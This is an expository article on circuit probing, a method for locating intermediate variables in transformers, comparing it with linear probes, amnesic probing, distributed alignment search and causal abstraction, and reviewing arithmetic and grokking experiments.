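# Circuit probing, a method for finding intermediate variables in transformers

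## How researchers test whether a network computes a variable

Circuit probing tests whether a transformer computes a particular intermediate variable, a quantity calculated on the way from input to output. For example, a language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" may first determine that the subject is plural. If so, the subject's syntactic number (whether it is singular or plural) would be an intermediate variable. But the model could also produce the right verb without computing this variable, for instance by having memorised which verbs tend to follow which phrases. Both methods give the same output on common sentences, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one the model uses.

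Circuit probing searches a trained model for a small set of neurons whose output sorts inputs by the hypothesised variable, then removes those neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University posted it as a preprint in November 2023, presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024 and revised the paper in February 2025. The work comes from Serre's lab and Pavlick's Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab. The paper was first titled *Uncovering Causal Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, but a later version replaced "Causal" with the more cautious "Intermediate".

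### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, each vector has 768 numbers.

The residual stream passes through a stack of blocks. An attention block lets a position collect information from earlier positions, which is the only way that anything about "keys" can reach the position of "cabinet". A feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Leaving aside a normalising step, each block reads the residual stream, computes a vector of the same length and adds it on:

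$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \text{block}(x_{\text{old}})$$

The vector a block adds is called its update. After the last block, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. If "are" scores higher than "is", the model gives "are" a higher probability of coming next.

The weights inside a block are matrices. In circuit probing, a neuron is one column of such a matrix. It takes in a whole vector and outputs a single number. (Other authors use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of any vector inside the network.) A network's activations are the vectors it produces while processing a particular input.

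### Probes

The simplest test is to train a second, much smaller model on the network's activations. For example, a researcher collects sentences labeled by whether the subject is singular or plural, runs the language model on each, saves the residual stream at the last token, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the saved vector. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. High accuracy on held-out sentences counts as evidence that the activations contain the variable.

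Probing takes little compute and requires labels for one variable but no theory about the rest of the computation. The language model is never given those labels. If a simple probe can read whether "keys" is singular or plural from the vector at "cabinet", attention has moved information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

Because a probe is trained on labels, it may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Suppose the vector records only *which* noun was the subject. A flexible enough probe can learn a list of plural nouns from its training data and score well, even if the language model never grouped those nouns together. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called the control task, in which each word is given a random label and the same probe is trained to predict it. The language model has no reason to represent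 random labels, so accuracy on them measures how much the probe can memorise. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that on some tasks probes do about as well on random labels as on real ones. Many researchers therefore use only linear probes, which may miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

Jin and Rinard also offer the most careful defence of probing. They treat the rules that generated the training text, the training of the language model and the training of the probe as one causal system. Write $\text{acc}(M_0, M_1)$ for the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from text generated by rules $M_0$ and the probe learns, and faces testing, on labels from rules $M_1$. The interesting quantity is how much accuracy would drop had the language model grown up on text from some other rules $M'$:

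$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M)$$

Measuring this directly means training the language model twice. Jin and Rinard's shortcut keeps the model and changes the probe's labels. They call $M'$ a valid baseline if its labels are no harder to predict, which they spell out as $\text{acc}(M', M') \geq \text{acc}(M, M)$ and $\text{acc}(M, M') \geq \text{acc}(M', M)$. If the probe then does better on the true labels than on the baseline labels, it follows that

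$$\text{acc}(M, M) > \text{acc}(M, M') \geq \text{acc}(M', M)$$

and the drop must be positive. So the language model itself contributed something, over and above the probe's skill. One catch is that both conditions refer to a model trained on $M'$, so in practice a researcher has to argue for them; checking them would take the very retraining that the shortcut avoids.

Jin and Rinard applied this to a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained on short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training text showed the starting grid, the final grid and a list of six to ten actions, but never the grids in between. They found that the model had still learned to represent the intermediate states, and that the representations carried over to new sequences of actions.

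I find it hard to see how the argument would transfer to English grammar, though, and Jin and Rinard acknowledge the difficulty. A baseline requires knowing what the text would have looked like under different rules, and they ask what a corpus would be like if "dog" were an adverb. Even a perfect baseline could show only that the model learned to represent the subject's number, not that later blocks use that representation to produce the verb.

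### Turning a probe into an intervention

Amnesic probing, introduced by Yanai Elazar and colleagues in 2021, directly tests whether a network uses a variable. The researcher erases from the activations the information that lets a linear probe read the variable, then runs the rest of the network and checks how the output changes. For example, if erasing subject number means the model no longer gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after plural subjects, the model presumably used the erased information.

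Researchers often erase the variable with LEACE, a method Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. Activations are useless to a linear classifier exactly when their average is the same for every value of the variable. LEACE therefore makes the singular and plural averages equal, using the linear adjustment that changes the activations least. A formula gives this adjustment, so the erasing step needs no iterative training.

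Erasure can mislead in both directions. It leaves nonlinearly encoded information intact, so the network may still use the variable even if its behaviour doesn't change. A drop in performance does not prove that the network uses the variable either, because the erased directions, such as those that separate plural from singular, usually carry other information too. If the variable is readable only because the vector records the word's identity, erasing the variable damages that record, and the model will fail whether or not it computes the variable. Lepori and colleagues encountered this problem with their arithmetic models. Erasing random directions for comparison controls for the amount of damage but not for which information is damaged.

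Counterfactual embeddings change the variable's value, whereas amnesic probing deletes it. The researcher trains a probe, takes the activation from a sentence with a singular subject, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the probe predicts "plural". If the model predicts "are" when given the altered activation, its later blocks use the same information as the probe. The best-known success is a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When they edited its activations so that a probe predicted a different board, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the new board.

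Such a result is hard to explain unless the network uses the board. A failure is much less informative, because gradient descent may find a change that flips the probe's output but has no meaningful effect on the rest of the network.

### Swapping in a value from another input

Causal abstraction starts from a complete hypothesis about the algorithm. The researcher draws a causal graph, a diagram of the variables and how each determines the next, and then checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as interventions on the graph.

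Suppose a network receives three numbers $(a, b, c)$ and returns $(a + b) \times c$, and researchers hypothesize that it first computes $s = a + b$ and then $s \times c$. To test this, they run the network on $(1, 1, 7)$, for which $s$ is 2, and record the activations that supposedly hold $s$. They then run it on $(2, 3, 4)$, for which $s$ is normally 5 and the output 20, and overwrite those activations with the recorded ones. In the causal graph, setting $s$ to 2 while $c$ stays at 4 gives 8, so the network should also return 8 if the hypothesis is correct.

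Wrong outputs are also informative. An output of 20 would suggest that the chosen activations have no influence, 14 that they hold $c$ along with the sum, and 16 that they hold only $a$. Researchers repeat this swap, called an interchange intervention, over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the graph's prediction. The method uses no probe, and the network itself produced every swapped-in value on a real input.

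The hard part is knowing which activations to swap, since networks tend to spread a variable over many coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the answer. It rotates the activation vector with a matrix $R$, swaps the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated vector, and rotates back:

$$h' = R^{\top}\left(D R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - D) R\, h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose first $k$ diagonal entries are one and the rest zero, $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the input under study, and $h_{\text{source}}$ comes from the input that supplies the new value. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's output after the swap agrees with the causal graph, while the network's weights stay fixed. In plain DAS, the researcher chooses $k$. Boundless DAS learns $k$ by replacing the abrupt change from ones to zeros with a gradual one that sharpens during training.

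Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case where the rotation mattered. A small network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Earlier work found no sets of individual units that behaved like the two checks, but the checks could be found after a rotation.

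DAS needs a causal graph that runs all the way from input to output, because it trains on the output that the graph predicts after each swap. Such a graph is easy to write for arithmetic, but nobody can write one for everything that bears on the next word of an English sentence. Researchers therefore restrict themselves to narrow templates that a short graph can describe. Lepori and colleagues designed circuit probing so that it needs labels for the variable but no full graph.

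### The objection to flexible maps

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. This is a problem for the definition, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a restriction to linear maps, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable. Every layer must give different activations to different inputs, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also be large enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in order.

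If every input produces a unique activation, an arbitrarily flexible map can identify the input from its activation, compute any variable from it, and write the value into the coordinates reserved for that variable. After the swap, the inverse map can return an activation that produces the required output. The test can therefore succeed even if the network never computed the variable, because the map can compute it instead.

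Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used flexible, reversible neural networks as the maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, these maps reached over 80% agreement with the algorithm in untrained networks with random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Agreement reached 100% in randomly initialised models. The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

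The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Linear maps also followed the largest model's actual ability much more closely over the course of training, though they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues say this evidence makes them lean towards the linear hypothesis, but they cannot formally justify the preference. They point out that the field had the same problem with probes, where a more powerful tool scores higher but its score is harder to interpret.

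Geiger and colleagues, who include two of the main developers of causal abstraction, accept the theorem. They also accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, since the map gives a recipe for controlling the network. But they deny that every such alignment explains anything. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do on untried inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. Linear maps are more promising because linearly readable information is plausibly available to later parts of the network. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

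This reply seems right, and the failure on new names fits it well. If it is right, a high score on swaps is not enough to show that a network computes a variable, even on held-out pairs, when those pairs resemble the training data too closely. The researcher also has to show that the map still works on different kinds of inputs, and there is no agreed standard for how different they should be.

### Scores on a common benchmark

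*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares, among other things, methods for locating causal variables. Each method gives a candidate location for a variable in a model. The test then replaces the activations there with those from another input, and the score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output. One of the variables is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the model should carry a 1. If the carry is replaced with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the output should change from 42 to 32.

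The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on three variables: the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the continent of a city, and the carried 1 in an addition. The first figure is the average score over layers, and the figure in brackets is the best layer's score.

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
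| Learned mask over coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Learned mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Swapping the whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

SAE features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of many candidate concepts, without being told which variable the researcher has in mind. These features did no better than the plain coordinates. DAS performed best overall, which Mueller and colleagues find unsurprising because it is the only method that uses the causal graph to build its features. A learned mask over plain coordinates did fairly well, which is relevant here because circuit probing also learns a mask, though over weights.

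For the carried one in addition, DAS averaged 31 in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model from Google, and the results were at chance. The models may not add by carrying, or they may encode the carry in a form that linear methods cannot isolate. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team in a follow-up competition made DAS more flexible by adding nonlinear steps to its training. This raised the average score for the continent variable in Llama from 75 to 84. They warn, drawing on Sutter and colleagues, that such a method may find variables that the model does not contain, and that the gains need further checks. The simpler of the team's two variants did about as well as the more powerful one on most variables. On the variable for the carried one, the simpler variant scored 53 and ordinary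 DAS scored 54.

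## How circuit probing works

Circuit probing grew out of an earlier project by the same three researchers on whether networks split a task into parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image models on an odd-one-out game. Each round showed four images, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the model had to pick the one that broke this rule. A model could check "inside" and "touching" separately or store a single template for the combination.

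To find out which, they froze the trained model and searched for a binary mask, a list of zeros and ones marking which weights to keep. The kept weights had to solve a simpler task in which only "inside" mattered. Then they inverted the mask, so the model kept only the weights that had been removed. If the model handles "inside" in a separate part of the network, the inverted model should fail when the odd image differs in "inside" but still succeed when it differs in "touching". Many models showed this pattern, including language models trained on grammatical agreement, though most did not separate the parts perfectly.

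This approach trains the mask on the network's final answers, so researchers have to build a new game for every variable. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick removed that requirement in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023). Their mask covers a single block, and they train it only on the updates that block adds to the residual stream, so researchers just need labels for the variable.

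### Training the mask

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular attention block in GPT-2 works out the number of the subject. The researcher collects sentence beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet", labels each one singular or plural, and chooses the position of the last word, where the model predicts the verb. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. Training then repeats four steps:

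1. Run a batch of sentences through the unmodified model up to the chosen block.
2. Run that block with the mask applied to its weights, and record its update at the chosen position.
3. Compute a loss that is low when updates with the same label point in similar directions and updates with different labels do not.
4. Add a penalty for the size of the mask, and adjust the mask by gradient descent.

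Training the mask does not involve the later blocks, so it uses no information about which verb the model predicts. A later change in the predicted verbs is therefore separate evidence.

Lepori and colleagues keep or drop whole neurons. Even the small one-layer models in their arithmetic experiments have 512 neurons in the attention block, and so about $10^{154}$ possible masks. Nobody can try them all, and gradient descent cannot move in jumps between zero and one. The method gets around this with continuous sparsification, a technique that Pedro Savarese and colleagues published in 2020 for shrinking networks. It assigns each neuron a number $s$ and multiplies the neuron's weights by

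$$m = \sigma(\beta s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

Every $s$ starts at zero, so every neuron starts at half strength. Training lasts 90 epochs (passes through the data), and $\beta$ rises after each one until it reaches 200. A neuron with $s = 0.02$ has a mask value of 0.505 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.982 when $\beta$ is 200. With $s = -0.02$, the value falls from 0.495 to 0.018. Raising $\beta$ therefore moves mask values close to zero or one even when $s$ is small. At the end, the method rounds the mask value to one if $s$ is positive and to zero if $s$ is negative.

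The size penalty is the sum of all mask values times a small constant $\lambda$, which is $10^{-6}$ for the one-layer models and $10^{-7}$ for GPT-2 Small. If a neuron does nothing to sort the updates, only the penalty acts on its $s$, pushing it below zero. When no neuron helps, the mask should be empty. In one arithmetic model, the mask was empty for two variables that the model does not use.

*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) describes the software, a Python library. The paper uses "subnetwork" for any subset of weights or neurons, and "circuit" only for a part of the model that performs some function. The distinction is useful because training can return a subnetwork even when the block does not compute the variable. According to the library's documentation, the masks by default leave biases (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums) untouched, so a removed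 neuron outputs the same value for every input.

### The loss, with an example

Circuit probing sorts the updates with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, adapted from earlier work. In the version that fits circuit probing, $u_i$ is the update for input $i$, $y_i$ its label and $b$ the number of inputs in the batch:

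$$L = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{\cos(u_i, u_j)}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\cos(u_i, u_k)}}$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. If we draw another input at random, with inputs more similar to input $i$ more likely to be drawn, the fraction is the probability that it has the same label as input $i$. We call this probability input $i$'s same-label share.

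Take a block that writes only two numbers. Two singular sentences give the updates (1, 2) and (1, −2), and two plural ones give (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The first coordinate holds the subject's number, while the second holds something unrelated and is larger. For (1, 2), the similarity to the other singular update is −0.6, and the similarities to the plural updates are 0.6 and −1. Its same-label share is

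$$\frac{e^{-0.6}}{e^{-0.6} + e^{0.6} + e^{-1}} \approx 0.20$$

By symmetry, the other three inputs have the same share. Removing the neuron that writes the second coordinate changes both singular updates to (1, 0) and both plural ones to (−1, 0). The share then rises to $e/(e + 2e^{-1}) \approx 0.79$, and the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.24, the lowest any mask can achieve with four inputs and two labels.

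The formula printed in the circuit probing paper differs from this one in two places. It has no logarithm, and it raises $e$ to the power of "cosine_dist", where Frosst and colleagues use minus the distance. If "cosine_dist" meant a distance (one minus the similarity), the best mask would discard the first neuron, which carries the subject's number. The share in the example would be 0.47 without that neuron, 0.36 with both neurons and 0.06 without the second. Lepori and colleagues describe the opposite aim in words, so "cosine_dist" most likely means similarity. The missing logarithm matters less. A logarithm gives badly sorted inputs more weight during training, but perfect sorting is the best outcome with or without it.

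### The decoding test and the ablation test

For the decoding test, the researcher runs the masked block on labelled sentences and stores one randomly chosen update per label. Each new sentence gets the label of the nearest stored update. In the example, if the stored updates from the full block are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), this classifier mislabels the other two sentences. With the mask on, it labels them correctly regardless of which updates are stored.

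Storing a single update per label makes the test strict. Frosst and colleagues point out that their loss can be low even when a class forms several clusters far apart, as long as each cluster contains only that class. A single stored update can represent only one of those clusters, so a circuit whose updates for plural subjects pointed in several directions would score poorly.

The ablation test inverts the mask, which removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the block. The researcher then runs the whole model and measures how its behaviour changes. In the example, the inverted mask leaves updates of (0, 2) and (0, −2), which give later blocks no information about the subject's number. If the model now confuses "is" and "are", it was presumably relying on this block for that information. Removing neurons can also break a model, so Lepori and colleagues compare the result in GPT-2 with the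 result of removing random sets of neurons of the same size.

Ablation is hard to interpret unless the circuit has passed the decoding test. In one arithmetic model, removing the neurons that circuit probing selected for $b^2$ destroyed the model's accuracy, even though the model did not use $b^2$ and those neurons did not compute it.

### Whether a mask can create a variable

Choosing which neurons to keep is itself a kind of training. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took a large image classifier with random weights and searched for a mask without training the weights. The masked network classified images about as well as a smaller network with trained weights, so a mask can evidently create a function that the original network did not perform.

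Circuit probing has much less capacity to do this, because it chooses among whole neurons rather than individual weights. For the attention block of a one-layer arithmetic model, it makes 512 yes-or-no choices. A linear probe that reads one of 113 possible values from the same model's 128-number vectors has 14,464 weights, each of which can take any value.

Subnetwork probing, a related method, also provides some experimental support. It trains a mask and a linear probe together. Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush, who introduced it in 2021, found that it scored higher than a nonlinear probe on pretrained models and lower on random ones, so it was better at detecting properties the model had learned and less prone to reporting ones it hadn't. (One software library has a function called *Circuit probing*, but it is a wrapper for subnetwork probing, not the method of Lepori and colleagues.)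 The equivalent check for circuit probing would be to train masks on an untrained copy of the model. Lepori and colleagues came close to this when they applied circuit probing at many points during an arithmetic model's training.

Neurons that cancel each other out are a harder case for circuit probing. Suppose two neurons in a feed-forward block both respond to plural subjects, and the block adds the output of one and subtracts the output of the other. The block's full update then contains no information about number. But a mask that drops the second neuron produces updates that do contain this information, so the circuit passes the decoding test. It may also pass the ablation test, because removing the first neuron leaves the second neuron's output uncancelled, which sends later blocks a signal they never normally receive. Removing random neurons would seldom reveal the problem, because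 the random sets would seldom include one of the pair.

Exact cancellation is unlikely, particularly in models trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so discourages pairs that cancel out. Partial cancellation seems more plausible. A simple safeguard is to check that an ordinary probe can decode the variable from the block's full, unmasked update. Lepori and colleagues ran such probes on their arithmetic models and got results very similar to those from probing the residual stream.

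### Whether the circuit is unique

Even if the block computes the variable, other sets of neurons might pass the same tests. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and found that many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, for example by copying or reversing them. They used continuous sparsification to find a circuit for each operation, but applied the mask to activations instead of weights, as circuit probing does, and trained it to reproduce the full model's output. Replacing the removed activations with zeros led to a noticeably different set of neurons than replacing them with average values, even where the circuit found with zeros closely reproduced the model's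 behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, had already noted that a circuit's behaviour depends partly on how researchers treat everything outside it. Circuit probing always sets the removed weights to zero, which is only one of the possible choices.

Mondorf and colleagues also tested the search on transformers whose true circuits were known, because a compiler had written the weights to carry out a given program. The search recovered every neuron in those circuits. Circuits in trained networks may be less clear-cut, though. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) tested whether six circuits from the literature preserve the model's behaviour, localise it and contain nothing superfluous. The hard-coded circuits met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying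 degrees.

To conclude that a block computes the subject's number, a researcher needs to find only one circuit that does so, even if others exist. The claim that those particular neurons are responsible is much harder to support, because other circuits might compute the number too.

Duplicates also weaken negative results, because a block may compute the variable even if removing the circuit changes nothing. If two groups of neurons in the block carry the same information, the size penalty favours keeping only one of them in the circuit. The inverted mask then removes that group but leaves the other in place, and the model may still choose the right verb. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their own method also does not guarantee that a circuit includes every neuron involved.

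### Whether neurons serve one purpose

The ablation test supports a conclusion about one variable only if the circuit does nothing besides compute that variable. Lepori and colleagues say this is unlikely to be completely true, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. They give two reasons to think the problem is manageable. The size penalty favors masks without unnecessary neurons, and a 2022 study of image models by Chris Hamblin and colleagues suggests that sparse circuits may be surprisingly single-purpose.

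The circuits in Lepori and colleagues' arithmetic models are not always sparse or separate. In a model that computes $a^2 - b^2$, the circuit for $a^2$ takes up 53.3% of the parameters and the circuit for $-b^2$ takes up 53.5%, so the two must overlap. In another model, the circuits for two different variables were mostly distinct in the matrix that attention uses to gather information, but shared nearly all their neurons in the matrix that writes the update. Lepori and colleagues therefore removed only the neurons in the first matrix. This is a sensible fix, but a researcher can make it only after finding and comparing the circuits for both variables.

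A neuron can also serve more than one purpose in less obvious ways. It may do one job when its output is positive and another when its output is negative, so removing it stops both. Or it may contribute only one concept at a time, but different concepts in different sentences. Removing a small circuit is less likely to cause such side effects than removing one that makes up half a block.

### Swapping and combining circuits

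Circuit probing can only remove a variable, whereas causal abstraction methods such as boundless DAS can replace the variable's value with its value from another input. Lepori and colleagues attribute this limitation to the fact that nobody yet knows how several circuits within a block combine to produce its single update.

A small feed-forward block shows the difficulty. Its first matrix has two neurons, whose outputs after the nonlinearity are $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its second matrix also has two neurons, which write the two coordinates of the update:

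$$u_1 = a h_1 + b h_2, \qquad u_2 = c h_1 + d h_2$$

Suppose the circuit consists of the neuron behind $h_1$ and the neuron that writes $u_1$. On its own, the circuit produces $(a h_1, 0)$, and the rest of the block produces $(0, d h_2)$. Neither output includes the terms $b h_2$ and $c h_1$, because each involves one neuron from the circuit and one from outside it. Adding the circuit's output for a plural sentence to the rest of the block's output for a singular one therefore doesn't give the update that the block would have produced had only the number changed.

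The same arithmetic affects the ablation test, because inverting the mask deletes $b h_2$ and $c h_1$ along with the circuit's own update, $a h_1$. Losing those two extra terms may change the model's behaviour even if the model never used the update that passed the decoding test.

Mondorf and colleagues merged pairs of circuits to study how they combine, keeping every neuron from either one. Some merged circuits could do tasks that neither original circuit could do alone. For example, the circuits for repeating a string and for reversing it both failed at "echo", which means copying a string and then adding its last symbol again, but the merged circuit got 78% of echo problems right. The full model had learned to echo during training, so merging probably restored access to an existing ability rather than creating a new one.

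Merging circuits could also reduce accuracy. The circuit for reversing strings reversed 96% of them correctly, compared with 27% for the circuit that swaps the first and last symbols and 45% for the merged circuit. If circuits simply added up, the neurons for swapping would not have interfered so badly with reversing.

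## What the arithmetic experiments showed

Researchers do not know in advance which variables GPT-2 computes, so they cannot check whether a method has found the right ones. Lepori and colleagues therefore began with small transformers trained on arithmetic. They could write out the plausible algorithms for these tasks as complete causal graphs and run every method on the same model.

The arithmetic uses remainders. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 113, so 55 + 71 = 13 (mod 113). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to adding on a loop instead of a line. Since the arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, few enough to generate them all and hold some back for testing.

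Each model has one attention block with four heads, one feed-forward block, and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The model reads the inputs, then a final token, where it gives its answer. Nothing in the input marks the tokens as numbers. Each token has an embedding, a starting vector that the model learns in training.

This test is fair but imperfect. The researchers know which algorithms would solve the task, but not which one the model learned, and it may have learned one they did not think of. The clearest errors therefore come from variables the task does not require.

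### Squares or sums

The first model computes $a^2 - b^2$ (mod 113). Since $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, it could square both inputs and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Lepori and colleagues trained it on 60% of the pairs, and it answered all the others correctly. They looked for all four intermediate variables ($a^2$, $b^2$, $a+b$ and $a-b$) at the final token, just after the attention block. The table gives percentages.

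| Test | $a^2$ | $-b^2$ | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing: decoding accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe: accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe: accuracy | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundless DAS: swaps giving the predicted answer | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's accuracy without the circuit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Model's accuracy after amnesic probing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

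Nearly all the evidence suggests that the model computes the squares as intermediate variables. Boundless DAS gives the best causal evidence, because a swap has to produce one particular answer out of 113, which a damaged model would produce only by luck. For the sum and the difference, circuit probing returned empty masks, so there was nothing to remove and accuracy stayed at 100%.

Lepori and colleagues also trained the finished model further on two new tasks. It learned $a^2$ faster than a model starting from random weights, but learned $a+b$ more slowly. This result is consistent with the others and does not depend on any method for reading activations.

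Amnesic probing supports the same conclusion only weakly, because erasing the sum also cut accuracy to 35.3%, even though a linear probe could not decode the sum before it was erased. This is probably because the sum has 113 possible values. LEACE equalises the average activations for all of them, which can remove up to 112 of the vector's 128 dimensions. The test set has only about 45 inputs for each sum, so the averages will differ somewhat by chance, and LEACE will remove those differences too.

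Counterfactual embeddings did not work. Lepori and colleagues could always alter an activation so that a probe decoded a different square, but the model then gave the matching answer only 1% of the time. Taken alone, this would suggest that the model does not use the squares. Given the other results, Lepori and colleagues conclude that the alterations changed the probe's output but made the activation unusable by the rest of the model.

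### Why 50% can be a failing score

The decoding test has an unusual chance level for squares. Both 2 and 111 have the square 4 (mod 113), and every other number except 0 also shares its square with one other number. (The paper's example misprints the 2 as a 4.) The test stores one update for each square, so the stored update for 4 comes from an input where $a$ is either 2 or 111.

Suppose the block copies $a$ to the final position without squaring it, and the stored update comes from an input with $a = 2$. New inputs with $a = 2$ will match it, but inputs with $a = 111$ will not. The classifier will be right for 57 of the 113 values, or about half. A score of 99% therefore means that the circuit produces similar updates for 2 and 111. For sums, copying $a$ and $b$ without adding them would score about 1%.

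Ordinary probes lack this protection because they train on thousands of labelled inputs, including both 2 and 111, and can learn separately that each belongs with 4. A model that only copied its inputs could therefore produce much the same linear probe results as in the table. A linear probe could decode the squares from such a model but not the sums, because it cannot learn a separate answer for every combination of two inputs. The probes' agreement with circuit probing here thus adds little evidence.

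### Variables the models do not use

The methods gave different results in the third experiment, where the model computes $a^2 + b$ (mod 113), a task that never requires $b^2$. Linear and nonlinear probes both recovered $b^2$ from the trained model with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to what copying alone would give.

The model needs $b$, so attention has to bring it to the final position. With 128 numbers available, the model can keep the 113 values of $b$ well apart, and a probe can then memorise the square of each. The same problem arises when a probe memorises a list of plural nouns. Using only linear probes does not solve it when the variable has so few possible inputs.

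In the second experiment, only the nonlinear probe gave a misleading result. The model performs two tasks, and a token at the start of the input indicates which one to do. Task 1 combines the remainder of $a$ after division by 29 with the remainder of $b$ after division by 31. Task 2 combines the same remainder of $a$ with the remainder of $c$ after division by 23. Every input contains all three numbers, so one is always irrelevant.

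Linear, nonlinear and circuit probing all found the two variables that each task uses. Boundless DAS also found them, with success rates of 93% to 94%. Of the three probing methods, only the nonlinear probe also decoded the irrelevant variable with high accuracy. Presumably attention largely ignores the irrelevant number but leaves enough information about it for the more flexible nonlinear probe to decode.

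Circuit probing's loss function, which rewards updates for clustering by label, does not by itself explain the method's advantage. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe with the same loss and tested it in the same way, with one stored vector per label. The probe scored poorly throughout, and in the third experiment it failed to distinguish $a^2$, which the model used, from the unused $b^2$.

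### Following a variable through training

The third experiment also tests whether circuit probing can detect a variable while a model is still learning it. Lepori and colleagues trained this model on only a third of the possible pairs, which led to grokking. In grokking, a model soon gets its training examples right but generalises to new ones only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022.

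Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a small transformer that groks addition (mod 113). The model converts each number into an angle and adds the angles. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, just as adding 113 leaves a remainder unchanged. The model then scores each possible answer $c$ with a sum of terms proportional to

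$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The model used five values of $k$, called its key frequencies. Adding several terms separates the right answer more clearly from the other answers.

Nanda and colleagues then examined earlier points in training. They measured how well the model did when they kept only the key frequencies in its output, and how badly it did on the training data when they removed those frequencies. The model memorised for roughly the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, it gradually built the angle algorithm, though its performance on new pairs barely changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removed what the model had memorised.

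*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a later explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. If this explanation is right, a generalising circuit can exist long before it controls the model's answers, and a method that isolates parts of a block might find it early.

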